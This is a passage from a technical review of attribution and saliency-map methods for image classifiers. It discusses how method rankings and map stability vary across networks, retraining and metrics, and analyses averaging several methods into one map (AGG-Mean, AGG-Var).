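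These results are limited evidence of faithfulness, because a map can be correct without pointing at the object. The pointing game is also too easy. When Nishankar and colleagues measured the share of the map's total score inside the object's exact outline, no method exceeded 0.60 on any network. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the image, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. They also measured faithfulness directly, as the correlation between attribution scores and the change in output when pixels were deleted. This correlation lay between −0.07 and 0.09 for every method and network, too narrow a range to separate the methods. Each deletion affected less than half a percent of the pixels, which may be too little to produce a usable signal. The networks also range from 9 million to 88 million weights, so the results don't separate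 the effect of design from that of size.

### Network or metric?

None of these benchmarks separates how much of the variation in rankings comes from the network and how much from the metric, but their published results allow a rough comparison. The last three correlations in the table are calculated from the ranks and scores that Klein and colleagues and Hesse and colleagues report.

| What changes | What stays the same | Rank correlation |
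|---|---|---|
| Network, average over pairs of eight (Nishankar and colleagues) | Pointing game | 0.35 |
| Convolutional networks to transformer (Klein and colleagues) | Average of 11 faithfulness metrics, three image datasets | 0.73 |
| Single to incremental deletion (Hesse and colleagues) | ResNet-50 | 0.64 |
| IDSDS to incremental deletion (Hesse and colleagues) | ResNet-50, apart from the fine-tuning | 0.37 |

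Changing the metric on one network can therefore reorder the methods about as much as changing the network under one metric. Meta-Rank supports this, since reversing the deletion order alone never left a strong correlation. The figures are not strictly comparable, because each benchmark has a different set of methods. Hesse and colleagues include many methods in both signed and absolute versions, on which their two tests are bound to differ.

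The value for LATEC is probably high because averaging over eleven metrics and three datasets smooths out many of the reversals that a single test case would show. The conflict with Meta-Rank is also partly about how to describe a correlation of 0.73. Duan and colleagues would class it as moderate and count it against consistency, whereas Klein and colleagues take it to mean that the ranking carries over.

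Papers can use the same method name for different attribution maps. Klein and colleagues keep only positive scores, Nishankar and colleagues take absolute values, and Hesse and colleagues test signed and absolute versions separately. Input times Gradient ranks first in the Meta-Rank table but is among the weaker methods on the IDSDS. Differences in the treatment of sign, the deletion procedure, the dataset and the network could all contribute to this discrepancy.

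The network's own effect on the ranking is clearest where a specific mechanism fails, as with Grad-CAM on linear attention. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) similarly reports that the stability of the maps themselves depends on the combination of network and method. Separating the causes of the smaller shifts in rank would take a joint statistical analysis of networks, datasets and metrics. Klein and colleagues have released all 378,000 of their scores, which would make such an analysis possible.

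## How the maps themselves change between networks

The ranking of methods can stay the same while every method's map moves to another part of the image, so the maps also need to be compared directly. Some researchers compare one network's maps before and after further training, some compare maps from retrained copies of one architecture, and others compare maps across architectures. A map can change little during training and still differ greatly from another network's map.

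### Maps before and after fine-tuning

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared the maps of three networks at two points in training. They trained DenseNet-201, ResNet-50V2 (a revised ResNet-50) and Inception v3, all pretrained on ImageNet, to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. They trained only the final classification layer for ten epochs (passes through the training data), then unfroze the earlier layers and trained those too for another ten, a step called fine-tuning. They compared each network's maps at epoch 8 with its maps at epoch 19. A map could change because the prediction changed, so they used only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs.

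The two attribution methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, are both variants of Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ still gives each feature map a single weight, whereas LayerCAM multiplies each location of a feature map by the gradient at that location, which preserves more detail. Elangovan and Ting scaled every map to run from 0 to 1 and marked the area $M$ where it exceeded 0.2. Their main measure is the overlap (intersection over union) of the marked areas before and after fine-tuning:

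$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M_{\text{before}} \cap M_{\text{after}}|}{|M_{\text{before}} \cup M_{\text{after}}|}$$

It is 1 if the two areas coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. A second measure, pattern correlation, is the ordinary correlation between the two maps' values.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
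| DenseNet-201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| Inception v3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| ResNet-50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

Measured by overlap, Inception's maps are the most stable under LayerCAM, and DenseNet's are the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability depends on the combination of network and method. They compare calling a network's explanations stable without naming the method to calling a result statistically significant without naming the test.

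The overlap depends on the method. It drops by about 0.13 for Inception and ResNet when Grad-CAM++ replaces LayerCAM, but by only 0.009 for DenseNet. The top two networks change places, but ResNet comes last under both methods, and also within each of the five classes, so the network has its own effect on the overlap.

The swap at the top also depends on how the classes are weighted. Rare classes get more weight in the averages, so tuberculosis makes up 53% of each average but only 4% of the test images.

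| Class | Weight | DenseNet, LayerCAM | Inception, LayerCAM | DenseNet, Grad-CAM++ | Inception, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.235 | 0.833 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.622 |
| Pneumonia | 0.087 | 0.711 | 0.774 | 0.677 | 0.606 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.528 | 0.617 | 0.775 | 0.615 | 0.688 |
| COVID-19 | 0.089 | 0.825 | 0.720 | 0.818 | 0.404 |
| Lung opacity | 0.062 | 0.695 | 0.767 | 0.691 | 0.725 |

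The choice of method changes whether DenseNet or Inception leads in only one of the five classes, pneumonia. If every image counts equally, Inception's lead under LayerCAM shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019, an effect that Elangovan and Ting class as negligible, while DenseNet's lead under Grad-CAM++ grows from 0.047 to 0.127.

Weighting affects which network scores best. Elangovan and Ting propose scoring a network by its average overlap minus the variance between methods, and report 0.736 for DenseNet and 0.675 for Inception. The same formula gives 0.694 for DenseNet and 0.706 for Inception when applied to the weighted overlaps in the first table.

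Under both attribution methods, pattern correlation ranks the three networks in the opposite order to overlap. ResNet, the least stable network by overlap, is the most stable by correlation. This is probably because overlap depends on how much of the image the maps cover. Two unrelated maps that each marked a random 87% of the image would have an expected overlap of 0.77, about the same as Inception's under LayerCAM. ResNet's Grad-CAM++ maps spread out during fine-tuning (their entropy rose by about half a bit), which lowers the overlap even if the peaks stay where they were. The choice of stability measure therefore matters at least as much here as the choice of attribution method.

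The experiment is also limited because both methods belong to the class activation family and use the same layer, so the results can't show how stable the networks would look under Integrated Gradients or LIME. The differences between two such similar methods do support the warning against relying on one method. However, DenseNet's apparent insensitivity to the choice of method has been shown only for two variants of Grad-CAM.

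Inception also had more left to learn than DenseNet. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.767 to 0.965 between the two epochs, while DenseNet's rose only from 0.935 to 0.941. Even when a network classifies an image correctly at both epochs, it may use different evidence each time, in which case a faithful map has to change.

Elangovan and Ting suggest architectural causes for the differences. DenseNet's layers reuse the features of all earlier layers, which may keep its maps coherent. Inception's parallel branches may change semi-independently during fine-tuning, and ResNet's skip connections may make it easier to move features around. They rightly call these ideas "hypothesis-generating", because the three networks differ in depth, width and connections, so comparing them cannot isolate any one cause.

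### Objections to testing with several methods

Elangovan and Ting answer three objections, one of which is that a single method is enough if the user chooses it well for the network and the task. They reply that nobody has established criteria for this choice, and that Grad-CAM dominates medical imaging by convention. They do accept stability claims explicitly limited to one method, so a hospital that always used LayerCAM could still report how stable its LayerCAM maps were.

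Elangovan and Ting argue that unstable maps matter even when the predictions remain accurate, because clinicians and regulators want trustworthy explanations before they adopt a system, and a highlighted region that moves while the diagnosis stays the same undermines trust. Among equally accurate networks, they would choose the one with the steadiest maps. Their argument relies on surveys and regulatory guidance, as their own experiment involved no clinicians. It also assumes that steadier maps are better, which doesn't follow if fine-tuning led the network to use a more relevant part of the image.

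The last objection is that attribution methods measure different things, so their disagreement is expected and informative. Elangovan and Ting partly agree, but they argue that this makes a general claim based on one method even harder to defend. They are also sceptical of aggregation as a remedy. If a network is stable under one method but not another, a hospital can't tell from a combined score which finding to act on. They would rather choose a network that does well under several methods before deployment. Their argument concerns combined stability scores, though, and a combined map could be more stable than either original map. They leave the link between stable networks and aggregation to future work. Whether the methods estimate a common quantity is a separate question.

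None of these overlaps compares one network's map with another's. Two networks could both score a perfect 1 and highlight opposite lungs throughout.

### Retrained copies of the same design

Two networks of the same design can produce different maps, so any comparison between designs needs a baseline. Training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order, so each run ends in a somewhat different network. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) retrained several classifiers while changing only the random seed, the order of the training images or the dropout rate (the share of units switched off at random during training). They computed maps with Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which estimates a feature's average contribution over many combinations of the other features.

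To compare copies $a$ and $b$, they trained a logistic regression to tell which copy a map came from. If its accuracy is $M_{ab}$ and there are $\alpha$ pairs of copies, the consistency is

$$C = 1-\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{(a,b)} 2\,\lvert M_{ab}-0.5\rvert$$

Accuracy at chance level (0.5) gives a consistency of 1, and perfect accuracy gives 0.

| Classifier | Images | Method | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
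| Support vector machine | Digits | SHAP | 0.94 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | Digits | SHAP | 0.22 |
| Small convolutional network | Digits | SHAP | 0.07 |
| ResNet-18 | Digits | SHAP | 0.00 |
| Ensemble of three DenseNet-121s | Chest X-rays | SHAP | 0.34 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | SHAP | 0.33 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | Integrated Gradients | 0.17 |

The support vector machine is an older kind of classifier whose training problem has essentially one best solution. Its copies therefore end up almost identical, which makes its high score a useful check on the measure. The deep networks scored far lower, even though copies of the same design had very similar accuracy. Watson and colleagues found no real link between a network's size or depth and its consistency. Combining three DenseNets into one classifier hardly improved consistency.

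A score of 0.33 means that the logistic regression identified the right copy about 83% of the time, not that only a third of each map agreed. If one copy's maps were always slightly brighter in a single corner pixel, a classifier could separate the copies perfectly and the consistency would be 0, though no viewer would notice the difference. Watson and colleagues chose the measure because it is sensitive to small differences. On the X-rays, they also found visible differences between copies, in the lungs and heart and in the background.

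One explanation for the inconsistency of attribution maps between copies of a network is that the networks differ internally, rather than that the attribution methods are unstable. In a comparison of small networks trained on digit images with different random seeds, the last layer was very similar across copies, but the convolutional layers were not. Two copies can therefore give nearly the same answers through different internal computations, in which case a faithful attribution method should produce different maps. The comparison does not rule out that the methods add instability of their own.

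Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, measured the size of the change more directly. They split the training data into five parts and trained five copies, each without one of the parts. For every image they compared the map from the copy that had not seen it with the maps from the copies that had. MeGe ("mean generalizability") uses the cases in which both copies classify the image correctly:

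$$\mathrm{MeGe} = \frac{1}{1+\bar{\delta}}$$

Here $\bar{\delta}$ is the average distance between the two maps, based on their rank correlation, so stable maps score close to 1. Unlike in the experiment by Watson and colleagues, the copies also differ in their training data.

A second measure, ReCo ("relative consistency"), tests whether the maps differ more when one copy is right and the other is wrong than when both are right. It is calculated using the distance that best separates the two groups, and ranges from 0 (no separation) to 1 (perfect separation). A method that returns the same map whatever the network predicts would get a perfect MeGe score but a poor ReCo score.

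RISE hides random parts of the image many times and averages the masks, weighted by the class score. On ResNet-50 and a 50-class subset of ImageNet, it scored 0.66 on MeGe and 0.59 on ReCo. Saliency scored 0.40 and 0.20, and SmoothGrad scored 0.36 and 0.02. Input times Gradient scored 0.50 on MeGe, higher than Saliency, but Fel and colleagues warn that multiplying by the image may explain the higher score, as it did for the bird in the parameter randomisation test.

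Fel and colleagues also damaged the networks by adding noise to up to 30% of their layers or by training them on wrong labels. MeGe and ReCo scores fell, while the faithfulness of the maps stayed about the same. A map can be perfectly faithful to a network that has learned little that generalizes, so a faithful map may still change when the network is retrained.

How much the maps change with retraining also depends on the kind of network. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, Fel and colleagues compared ResNet-18 with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does. The two kinds had similar accuracy, around 78%. These are the ReCo scores:

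| Method | ResNet-18 | 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Saliency | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Input times Gradient | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |

The constraint limits how steep the network's function can be, which probably explains why the methods that use the gradient at the pixels gain most. SmoothGrad rises from near the bottom to first, while Grad-CAM++ falls to last. This is good evidence that stability under retraining depends on the combination of network and method, and it covers a wider range of methods than the X-ray experiment with LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. However, the 78% accuracy is low for CIFAR-10, and the benefit may not carry over to networks with competitive accuracy on large photographs.

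### Two designs compared with two copies

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) compared how maps change when a network is retrained and when its architecture is changed. They trained two copies of Inception v3 and one DenseNet-121 to detect pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and did the same for pneumonia. They used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical maps, to compare the maps from eight methods. They call the similarity between the two Inception copies' maps repeatability and the similarity between the Inception and DenseNet maps reproducibility.

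For pneumonia, repeatability was higher than reproducibility for every method. The same was true of most methods for pneumothorax, but SmoothGrad and its combination with Integrated Gradients gave more similar maps across architectures than across retrained copies of the same architecture. SmoothGrad had the lowest repeatability in both tasks, 0.176 for pneumothorax and 0.270 for pneumonia. Its reproducibility for pneumonia was 0.184, so maps from two Inceptions differed almost as much as maps from an Inception and a DenseNet. With maps this fine-grained, researchers who train each architecture only once can easily mistake the effect of retraining for an effect of architecture.

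The most stable method was XRAI, which divides the image into regions and ranks them by their Integrated Gradients scores. It also failed the parameter randomisation test. Arun and colleagues report the two results separately, but together they give a better idea of what XRAI's stability is worth:

| XRAI maps compared | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Two trained Inception copies, same X-ray | 0.643 | 0.836 |
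| Inception and DenseNet, same X-ray | 0.487 | 0.754 |
| Trained and fully randomised Inception, same X-ray | 0.814 | 0.723 |
| One trained Inception, different X-rays | 0.631 | 0.646 |

For pneumothorax, two trained copies of the network produced maps of the same X-ray that were barely more similar than one copy's maps of different X-rays. A trained network's map resembled a randomised network's map more than it resembled a second trained network's map. Much of XRAI's stability may therefore come from how it divides the image into regions, which depends little on the network. For pneumonia, however, the trained copies' maps resembled each other more than they resembled the randomised network's maps.

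Arun and colleagues set the minimum acceptable similarity at 0.5 because it is the midpoint of the scale. The similarity between maps of different X-rays is a better minimum because it accounts for how smooth or noisy a method's maps are. By that standard, XRAI's reproducibility for pneumothorax is worse than chance, whereas with a fixed threshold of 0.5 it appears to fall only slightly short. Arun and colleagues also note that two networks need not have the same explanation, but they consider some agreement desirable when the networks perform equally well.

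### Similar predictions from different evidence

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, compared more network designs on a less common task, predicting how authentic people judge AI-generated images to be. They froze all the existing layers of six pretrained networks and trained a small new output module on top, ten times for each network. They then computed maps with Grad-CAM, LIME and multiscale pixel masking, a form of occlusion with squares of three sizes.

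Grad-CAM maps were very stable across the ten versions of each design. Their average correlation was 0.99 for four of the designs, 0.85 for EfficientNet-B3 and 0.78 for DenseNet-161. This does not contradict the low consistency that Watson and colleagues found, because the ten versions shared the same frozen layers and differed only in the new module and its training images, which ruled out most of the usual variation between copies.

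Maps from different network designs agreed much less. Correlations were low to moderate for Grad-CAM and mostly low for LIME. For pixel masking, they averaged near zero, except between VGG-16 and VGG-19 (0.35). Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the Grad-CAM and LIME maps across the ten versions of each design before comparing designs, so random variation in the output module is unlikely to explain the disagreement. However, LIME's linear models fitted the networks only moderately well, which adds error to its maps.

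Some of the disagreement between maps probably reflects real differences between the networks. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality were strongly correlated (0.84), so a network could predict authenticity by tracking quality. After controlling for quality, Re Depaolini and Hasson found that the two VGGs' predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity, while those of the other four networks kept a correlation of 0.15 to 0.24. The VGGs' Grad-CAM maps also differed from those of the other networks. If two networks rely on different cues, their maps should differ, and forcing the maps to agree would hide that difference.

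### A consensus of eighty networks

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) looked for what the maps of many networks have in common. In *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, they applied one attribution method at a time to 81 networks trained on ImageNet and 85 trained to recognise bird species. For SmoothGrad, they scaled each network's map to run from 0 to 1, then took the unweighted average at each pixel. They used a similar average for LIME.

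The bird photographs come with exact outlines of the birds, and the consensus map matched those outlines better than any single network's map did. A consensus map from about 15 randomly selected networks did nearly as well as one from all 85.

More accurate networks had maps closer to the consensus. On ImageNet, the correlation between accuracy and closeness was 0.81 with LIME and 0.78 with SmoothGrad. On the bird images, it was 0.91 and 0.88, respectively. This suggests that accurate networks rely on much of the same evidence. The difference in tasks may explain why agreement was weak in the authenticity experiment. A photograph of one bird has an obvious region that every successful network must use, while people can judge an image inauthentic because of the hands, the lighting or the texture of a wall. Li and colleagues note that the consensus may not match the object's outline when an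 image contains several objects.

The choice of networks also affects the consensus. Many of the 81 networks are related, and a large family pulls the average towards its own maps. Li and colleagues tested this by scoring 16 ResNets against 20 different committees. The scores barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 with the original scores. But each committee included all 16 ResNets and only 10 to 20 other networks, so the 20 committees were not fully independent.

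Unlike averaging over methods, averaging over networks produces a consensus map of what many networks tend to use in an image. If one network classifies a bird by the branch it sits on, and the others use the bird, the consensus map will highlight the bird and wrongly explain the first network's decision.

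## Averaging five methods on five ImageNet networks

*Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (Rieger and Hansen, 2019; last revised March 2020) makes the best-known case for averaging the maps of several methods. Rieger and Hansen combined Saliency, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, and they treat each map as an imperfect estimate of one true map.

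### AGG-Mean and AGG-Var

Raw scores come in different units, so Rieger and Hansen first scale each map to sum to one. If $E_j$ is the map from method $j$, $i$ runs over the pixels and there are $J$ methods, then

$$\tilde{E}_j = \frac{E_j}{\sum_i E_{j,i}}, \qquad \text{AGG-Mean} = \bar{E} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\tilde{E}_j$$

AGG-Var also takes account of how much the methods disagree at each pixel. It divides the average by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the $J$ scaled scores plus a constant $\varepsilon$:

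$$\text{AGG-Var}_i = \frac{\bar{E}_i}{\sigma_i+\varepsilon}$$

A pixel therefore keeps more of its score when the methods agree on it than when they disagree. Rieger and Hansen set $\varepsilon$ to ten times the mean standard deviation. A small example with two maps of four regions shows that the size of $\varepsilon$ matters a great deal. The mean standard deviation in this example is 0.10, so their rule gives $\varepsilon = 1$.

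| Region | Map A | Map B | AGG-Mean | Standard deviation | AGG-Var, $\varepsilon=1$ | AGG-Var, $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 10.0 |

With $\varepsilon = 1$, AGG-Var ranks the regions in the same order as AGG-Mean. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, region 4 moves to first place only because both maps give it the same low score. The larger constant prevents this, but it also usually keeps AGG-Var close to the plain average. A pixel whose standard deviation is three times the mean loses only 23% of its score compared with a pixel on which all the methods agree.

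### Why the average beats the typical method

Suppose that a true map $t$ exists, and measure the error of a map by its squared distance from $t$, added up over the pixels. Rieger and Hansen derive an identity that links the error of the average to the errors of the individual maps. The derivation starts by splitting the difference between a scaled map and the true one into two parts:

$$\tilde{E}_j - t = (\tilde{E}_j - \bar{E}) + (\bar{E} - t)$$

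Squaring both sides gives

$$\lVert\tilde{E}_j - t\rVert^2 = \lVert\tilde{E}_j - \bar{E}\rVert^2 + \lVert\bar{E} - t\rVert^2 + 2\,(\tilde{E}_j - \bar{E})\cdot(\bar{E} - t)$$

The next step is to average this over the methods. The deviations $\tilde{E}_j - \bar{E}$ add up to zero, because $\bar{E}$ is their mean, so the last term disappears:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{J}\sum_j\lVert\tilde{E}_j - t\rVert^2}_{\text{typical method's error}} = \underbrace{\lVert\bar{E} - t\rVert^2}_{\text{average map's error}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{J}\sum_j\lVert\tilde{E}_j - \bar{E}\rVert^2}_{\text{spread between methods}}$$

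The spread can't be negative, so the average map is never worse than the typical method, and it is better whenever the methods disagree. The improvement equals the spread, which a user can calculate without knowing the true map.

If the true map is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0), map A from the table has an error of $0.1^2+0.2^2+0^2+0.1^2 = 0.06$ and map B has an error of 0.10, so the typical error is 0.08. The average map is (0.45, 0.30, 0.15, 0.10), with an error of 0.015. The spread is 0.065, and $0.015 + 0.065 = 0.08$. Here the average also has a smaller error than map A, the better of the two, because the errors partly cancel. Map A scores region 1 too high and region 2 too low, while map B does the reverse.

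### When the best method beats the average

The identity does not guarantee that the average map is at least as accurate as the best single method's map. Suppose one method returns the true map exactly and another returns (0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6), which has an error of 0.66. The average map is (0.25, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30). Its error of 0.165 is half the typical error of 0.33 but worse than the first method's error of zero. Its highest value is for region 4, which the network does not use.

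Whether the average beats the best method depends on how much worse the other methods are and how their errors are related. If the errors are uncorrelated (their dot products are zero), the error of the average of $J$ maps is their mean error divided by $J$. The average then beats the best method as long as the mean error is less than $J$ times the best error. With two methods, the worse one may have up to three times the error of the better one. With five, the other methods could be much worse than the best, but methods that start from the same gradient are unlikely to have uncorrelated errors. SmoothGrad, for instance, is an average of noisy Saliency maps.

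Averaging can't remove an error that all the methods share. Each map can be written as $\tilde{E}_j = t + b + n_j$, where $b$ is the shared error and $n_j$ is the rest. The average is then $t + b + \bar{n}$. Adding methods may shrink $\bar{n}$ towards zero, but it doesn't change $b$. For example, suppose another 0.1 moves from region 1 to region 4 in both map A and map B, as if both methods responded to the same misleading edge. The typical error rises from 0.08 to 0.13 and the average's error from 0.015 to 0.065, but the spread is still 0.065. Close agreement between methods therefore doesn't show that they are accurate, and AGG-Var, which rewards agreement, can't detect a shared error.

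A lower squared error also doesn't guarantee a better ranking of the regions, which is all that a deletion test uses. Suppose the true map of three regions is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) and two methods return (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). Each method correctly ranks one of the two important regions first. Their average, (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), lowers the squared error from 0.215 to 0.135 but ranks the least important region first. So only experiments can show whether averages do well on deletion tests.

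### The ImageNet experiment

Rieger and Hansen ran this experiment on five ImageNet networks: Inception, ResNet-101, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Xception, a relative of Inception that, like MobileNet, treats each channel separately. They scored the maps with IROF, the superpixel deletion test from their companion paper *IROF* (Rieger and Hansen, 2020). The SLIC algorithm divided each image into 300 superpixels, and they replaced the removed ones with the dataset's mean colour. They kept only the positive scores in each map, after checking that this made a negligible difference to the single methods.

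The companion paper reports the single-method scores for 100 randomly chosen images that the network classified correctly. It includes two controls that don't use the network, a random ranking and a Sobel edge detector. It multiplies the scores by 100.

| Map | Inception | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 60.3 | 61.0 | 65.5 | 68.4 | 50.1 |
| Edge detector | 71.5 | 74.5 | 75.6 | 79.6 | 68.3 |
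| LIME (not in the average) | 74.0 | 67.6 | 66.7 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| Saliency | 76.2 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 81.4 | 72.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 79.8 | 73.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 77.9 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 83.9 | 75.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 78.7 | 77.8 | 78.5 | 86.1 | 73.5 |

Rieger and Hansen report that AGG-Mean had the highest score on four of the five networks. On the fifth, ResNet-50, it tied with Guided Backpropagation, the best single method, at 80.9. That is 3.0 points above 77.9, the mean score of the five methods it combines. Few users would have chosen Guided Backpropagation in 2019, a year after it failed the parameter randomisation test, and a user who picked one of the other four methods at random would have scored lower than AGG-Mean.

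On ResNet-50, AGG-Mean scores 15.4 points more than the random control. The edge detector, a control that doesn't use the network, achieves about two thirds of that gain (10.1 points). It probably does well because superpixels with many edges tend to lie on the object, and most ImageNet photographs have one main object. On an Xception network for skin diseases, the edge detector (30.3) even scored higher than Saliency (25.7) and Integrated Gradients (29.2).

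The precision of the scores is also unclear. The companion paper gives all standard errors as below 0.05 but doesn't state whether this is on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100. If it were 0 to 100, the scores of individual images would have to lie within about half a point of each other, which is implausible for photographs. The limit is therefore probably five points on the table's scale, more than most of the differences between methods. The true standard errors may be well below that, and comparisons on the same images are more precise than the separate errors suggest. Still, a lead of a point or two on 100 images is weak evidence, and AGG-Mean's consistent lead across several networks is more convincing than the size of any one gap.

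The result could also depend on the replacement colour. To check IROF itself, Rieger and Hansen removed the top 10% of superpixels from 40 images and tested whether Saliency did better than a random ranking. The difference was significant when they used the mean colour ($p = 0.000004$) but not when they used black ($p = 0.12$). This is a good reason to prefer the mean colour, but it does not show whether AGG-Mean would keep its lead with other replacements.

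The aggregation paper's main table treats higher IROF scores as better, but an appendix that compares the methods in pairs treats lower ratios of IROF scores as better. The main table is correct, since IROF measures the area above the curve and the random ranking has the lowest score on every network. *Relational Local Explanations* (2022), which applies IROF to another attribution method on ResNet-50, also treats higher scores as better. The appendix's ratios would agree with this only if they compared areas below the curve or had the competing method's score in the numerator. They should not count as further support for AGG-Mean until someone recalculates them.

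Rieger and Hansen also compared the maps with human annotations. This is another case in which the average did not beat the best single method, but it doesn't contradict the IROF result, because the annotations record what people consider important.

### The dispute over a true map

In the identity, $t$ stands for a true map that every method estimates, but the algebra holds for any $t$. If $t$ were a photograph of a cat, scaled to sum to one, the average of five attribution maps would still be closer to it than the typical map is. The identity therefore cannot show that the average approaches anything meaningful. That requires a separate reason to think that the methods estimate the same thing.

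Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give reasons to think that they do not. They show that eight attribution methods all approximate the network $f$ by a simple linear model $g$ in the neighbourhood of the image $x_0$. Each method finds the model with the smallest expected loss over a set of altered images:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{Z}}\ \ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

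Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the class of linear models, $\xi$ is a random alteration drawn from the neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}$, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch between $f$ and $g$ on the altered image. The attribution map is the weights of $g^*$. The methods differ in the neighbourhood and in whether $g$ must match the network's slope or its output.

| Method | Altered images | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
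| Saliency | Tiny random noise added | Slope |
| SmoothGrad | Larger random noise added | Slope |
| C-LIME, a version of LIME with continuous noise | Larger random noise added | Output |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole image scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slope |
| Input times Gradient | Whole image scaled by a factor just below 1 | Slope |
| Occlusion | One feature removed at a time | Change in output |
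| LIME, KernelSHAP | Random subsets of features removed | Output |

For a network that computes $f = 3a + b$ from two pixels, with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.9$, Saliency returns the slopes (3, 1), which scale to (0.75, 0.25). Input times Gradient returns the contributions (0.3, 0.9), which scale to (0.25, 0.75). Both maps are right, since the output is three times as sensitive to pixel $a$ as to pixel $b$, while pixel $b$ supplies three quarters of the current output. Averaging them therefore cancels no error, and the result, (0.5, 0.5), is neither the sensitivity nor the contribution.

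Han and colleagues go on to prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ be the worst-case loss of the best linear model over all possible inputs:

$$d(f,\mathcal{G}) = \min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \max_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\ \ell(f,g,0,x)$$

For any explanation $g^*$ that is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its largest loss is at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$. In the proof, this second neighbourhood is the straight line from $x_0$ to $x_{\text{adv}}$, the input on which $g^*$ has its largest loss overall. The largest loss on this line is therefore the worst-case loss of $g^*$, which can't be smaller than that of the best linear model.

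The theorem also applies to averages, because the average of several linear models is itself linear, so no way of averaging such maps can produce one that is accurate in every neighbourhood. But the theorem does not limit how far away $x_{\text{adv}}$ may be. It could be an image of static that no camera would take, and a map that fails only there may be good enough in practice. The theorem also gives no constraint when the network is itself linear, since $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ is then zero.

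Of the five methods that Rieger and Hansen averaged, Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients fit this framework, but only in their signed forms. A map without negative scores can't reproduce a model with negative weights. Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM, the two highest-scoring individual methods on ResNet-50, don't fit. Han and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work to class both as methods whose maps are independent of the model. For Grad-CAM, this classification is hard to reconcile with its passing the parameter randomisation test.

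Supporters of averaging can reply that they don't need a true map. A faithfulness test such as IROF uses only the network's responses to altered images, so it can compare an average with its components even if the components measure different things. On this view, the identity only motivates averaging, and the evidence for AGG-Mean is its score on the five networks.

The reply is sound, but it means that the choice of test determines what counts as a good map. Han and colleagues showed this with a neural network that predicts life expectancy from tabular national statistics. They altered the features each method had ranked least important and measured the change in the prediction, which should be small. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Input times Gradient did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and Saliency did best.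 IROF replaces whole superpixels with a flat colour, which is much closer to setting features to zero. AGG-Mean's lead is therefore evidence about removing image regions and may not extend to slight changes in brightness.

If a user knows which alterations matter, Han and colleagues recommend the method built for that neighbourhood. Averaging it with others would probably make the result worse, as in the example of the perfect map. This advice works only if such a method exists and can be computed accurately. None of the five methods in AGG-Mean calculates the effect of removing superpixels one after another, so none is ideal for IROF, and their average could score higher than any of them. Averaging is therefore most useful when the user doesn't know which alterations matter, or when nobody has built a method for the user's purpose.

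Some researchers doubt that even a single map tells the user much. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much an explanation tells users about the network's function when they already know the prediction. Common methods are not informative if users assume little or nothing about that function. They become informative if users can assume that it is robust or simple, but averaging maps does not supply that assumption.

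### Normalisation as hidden weighting

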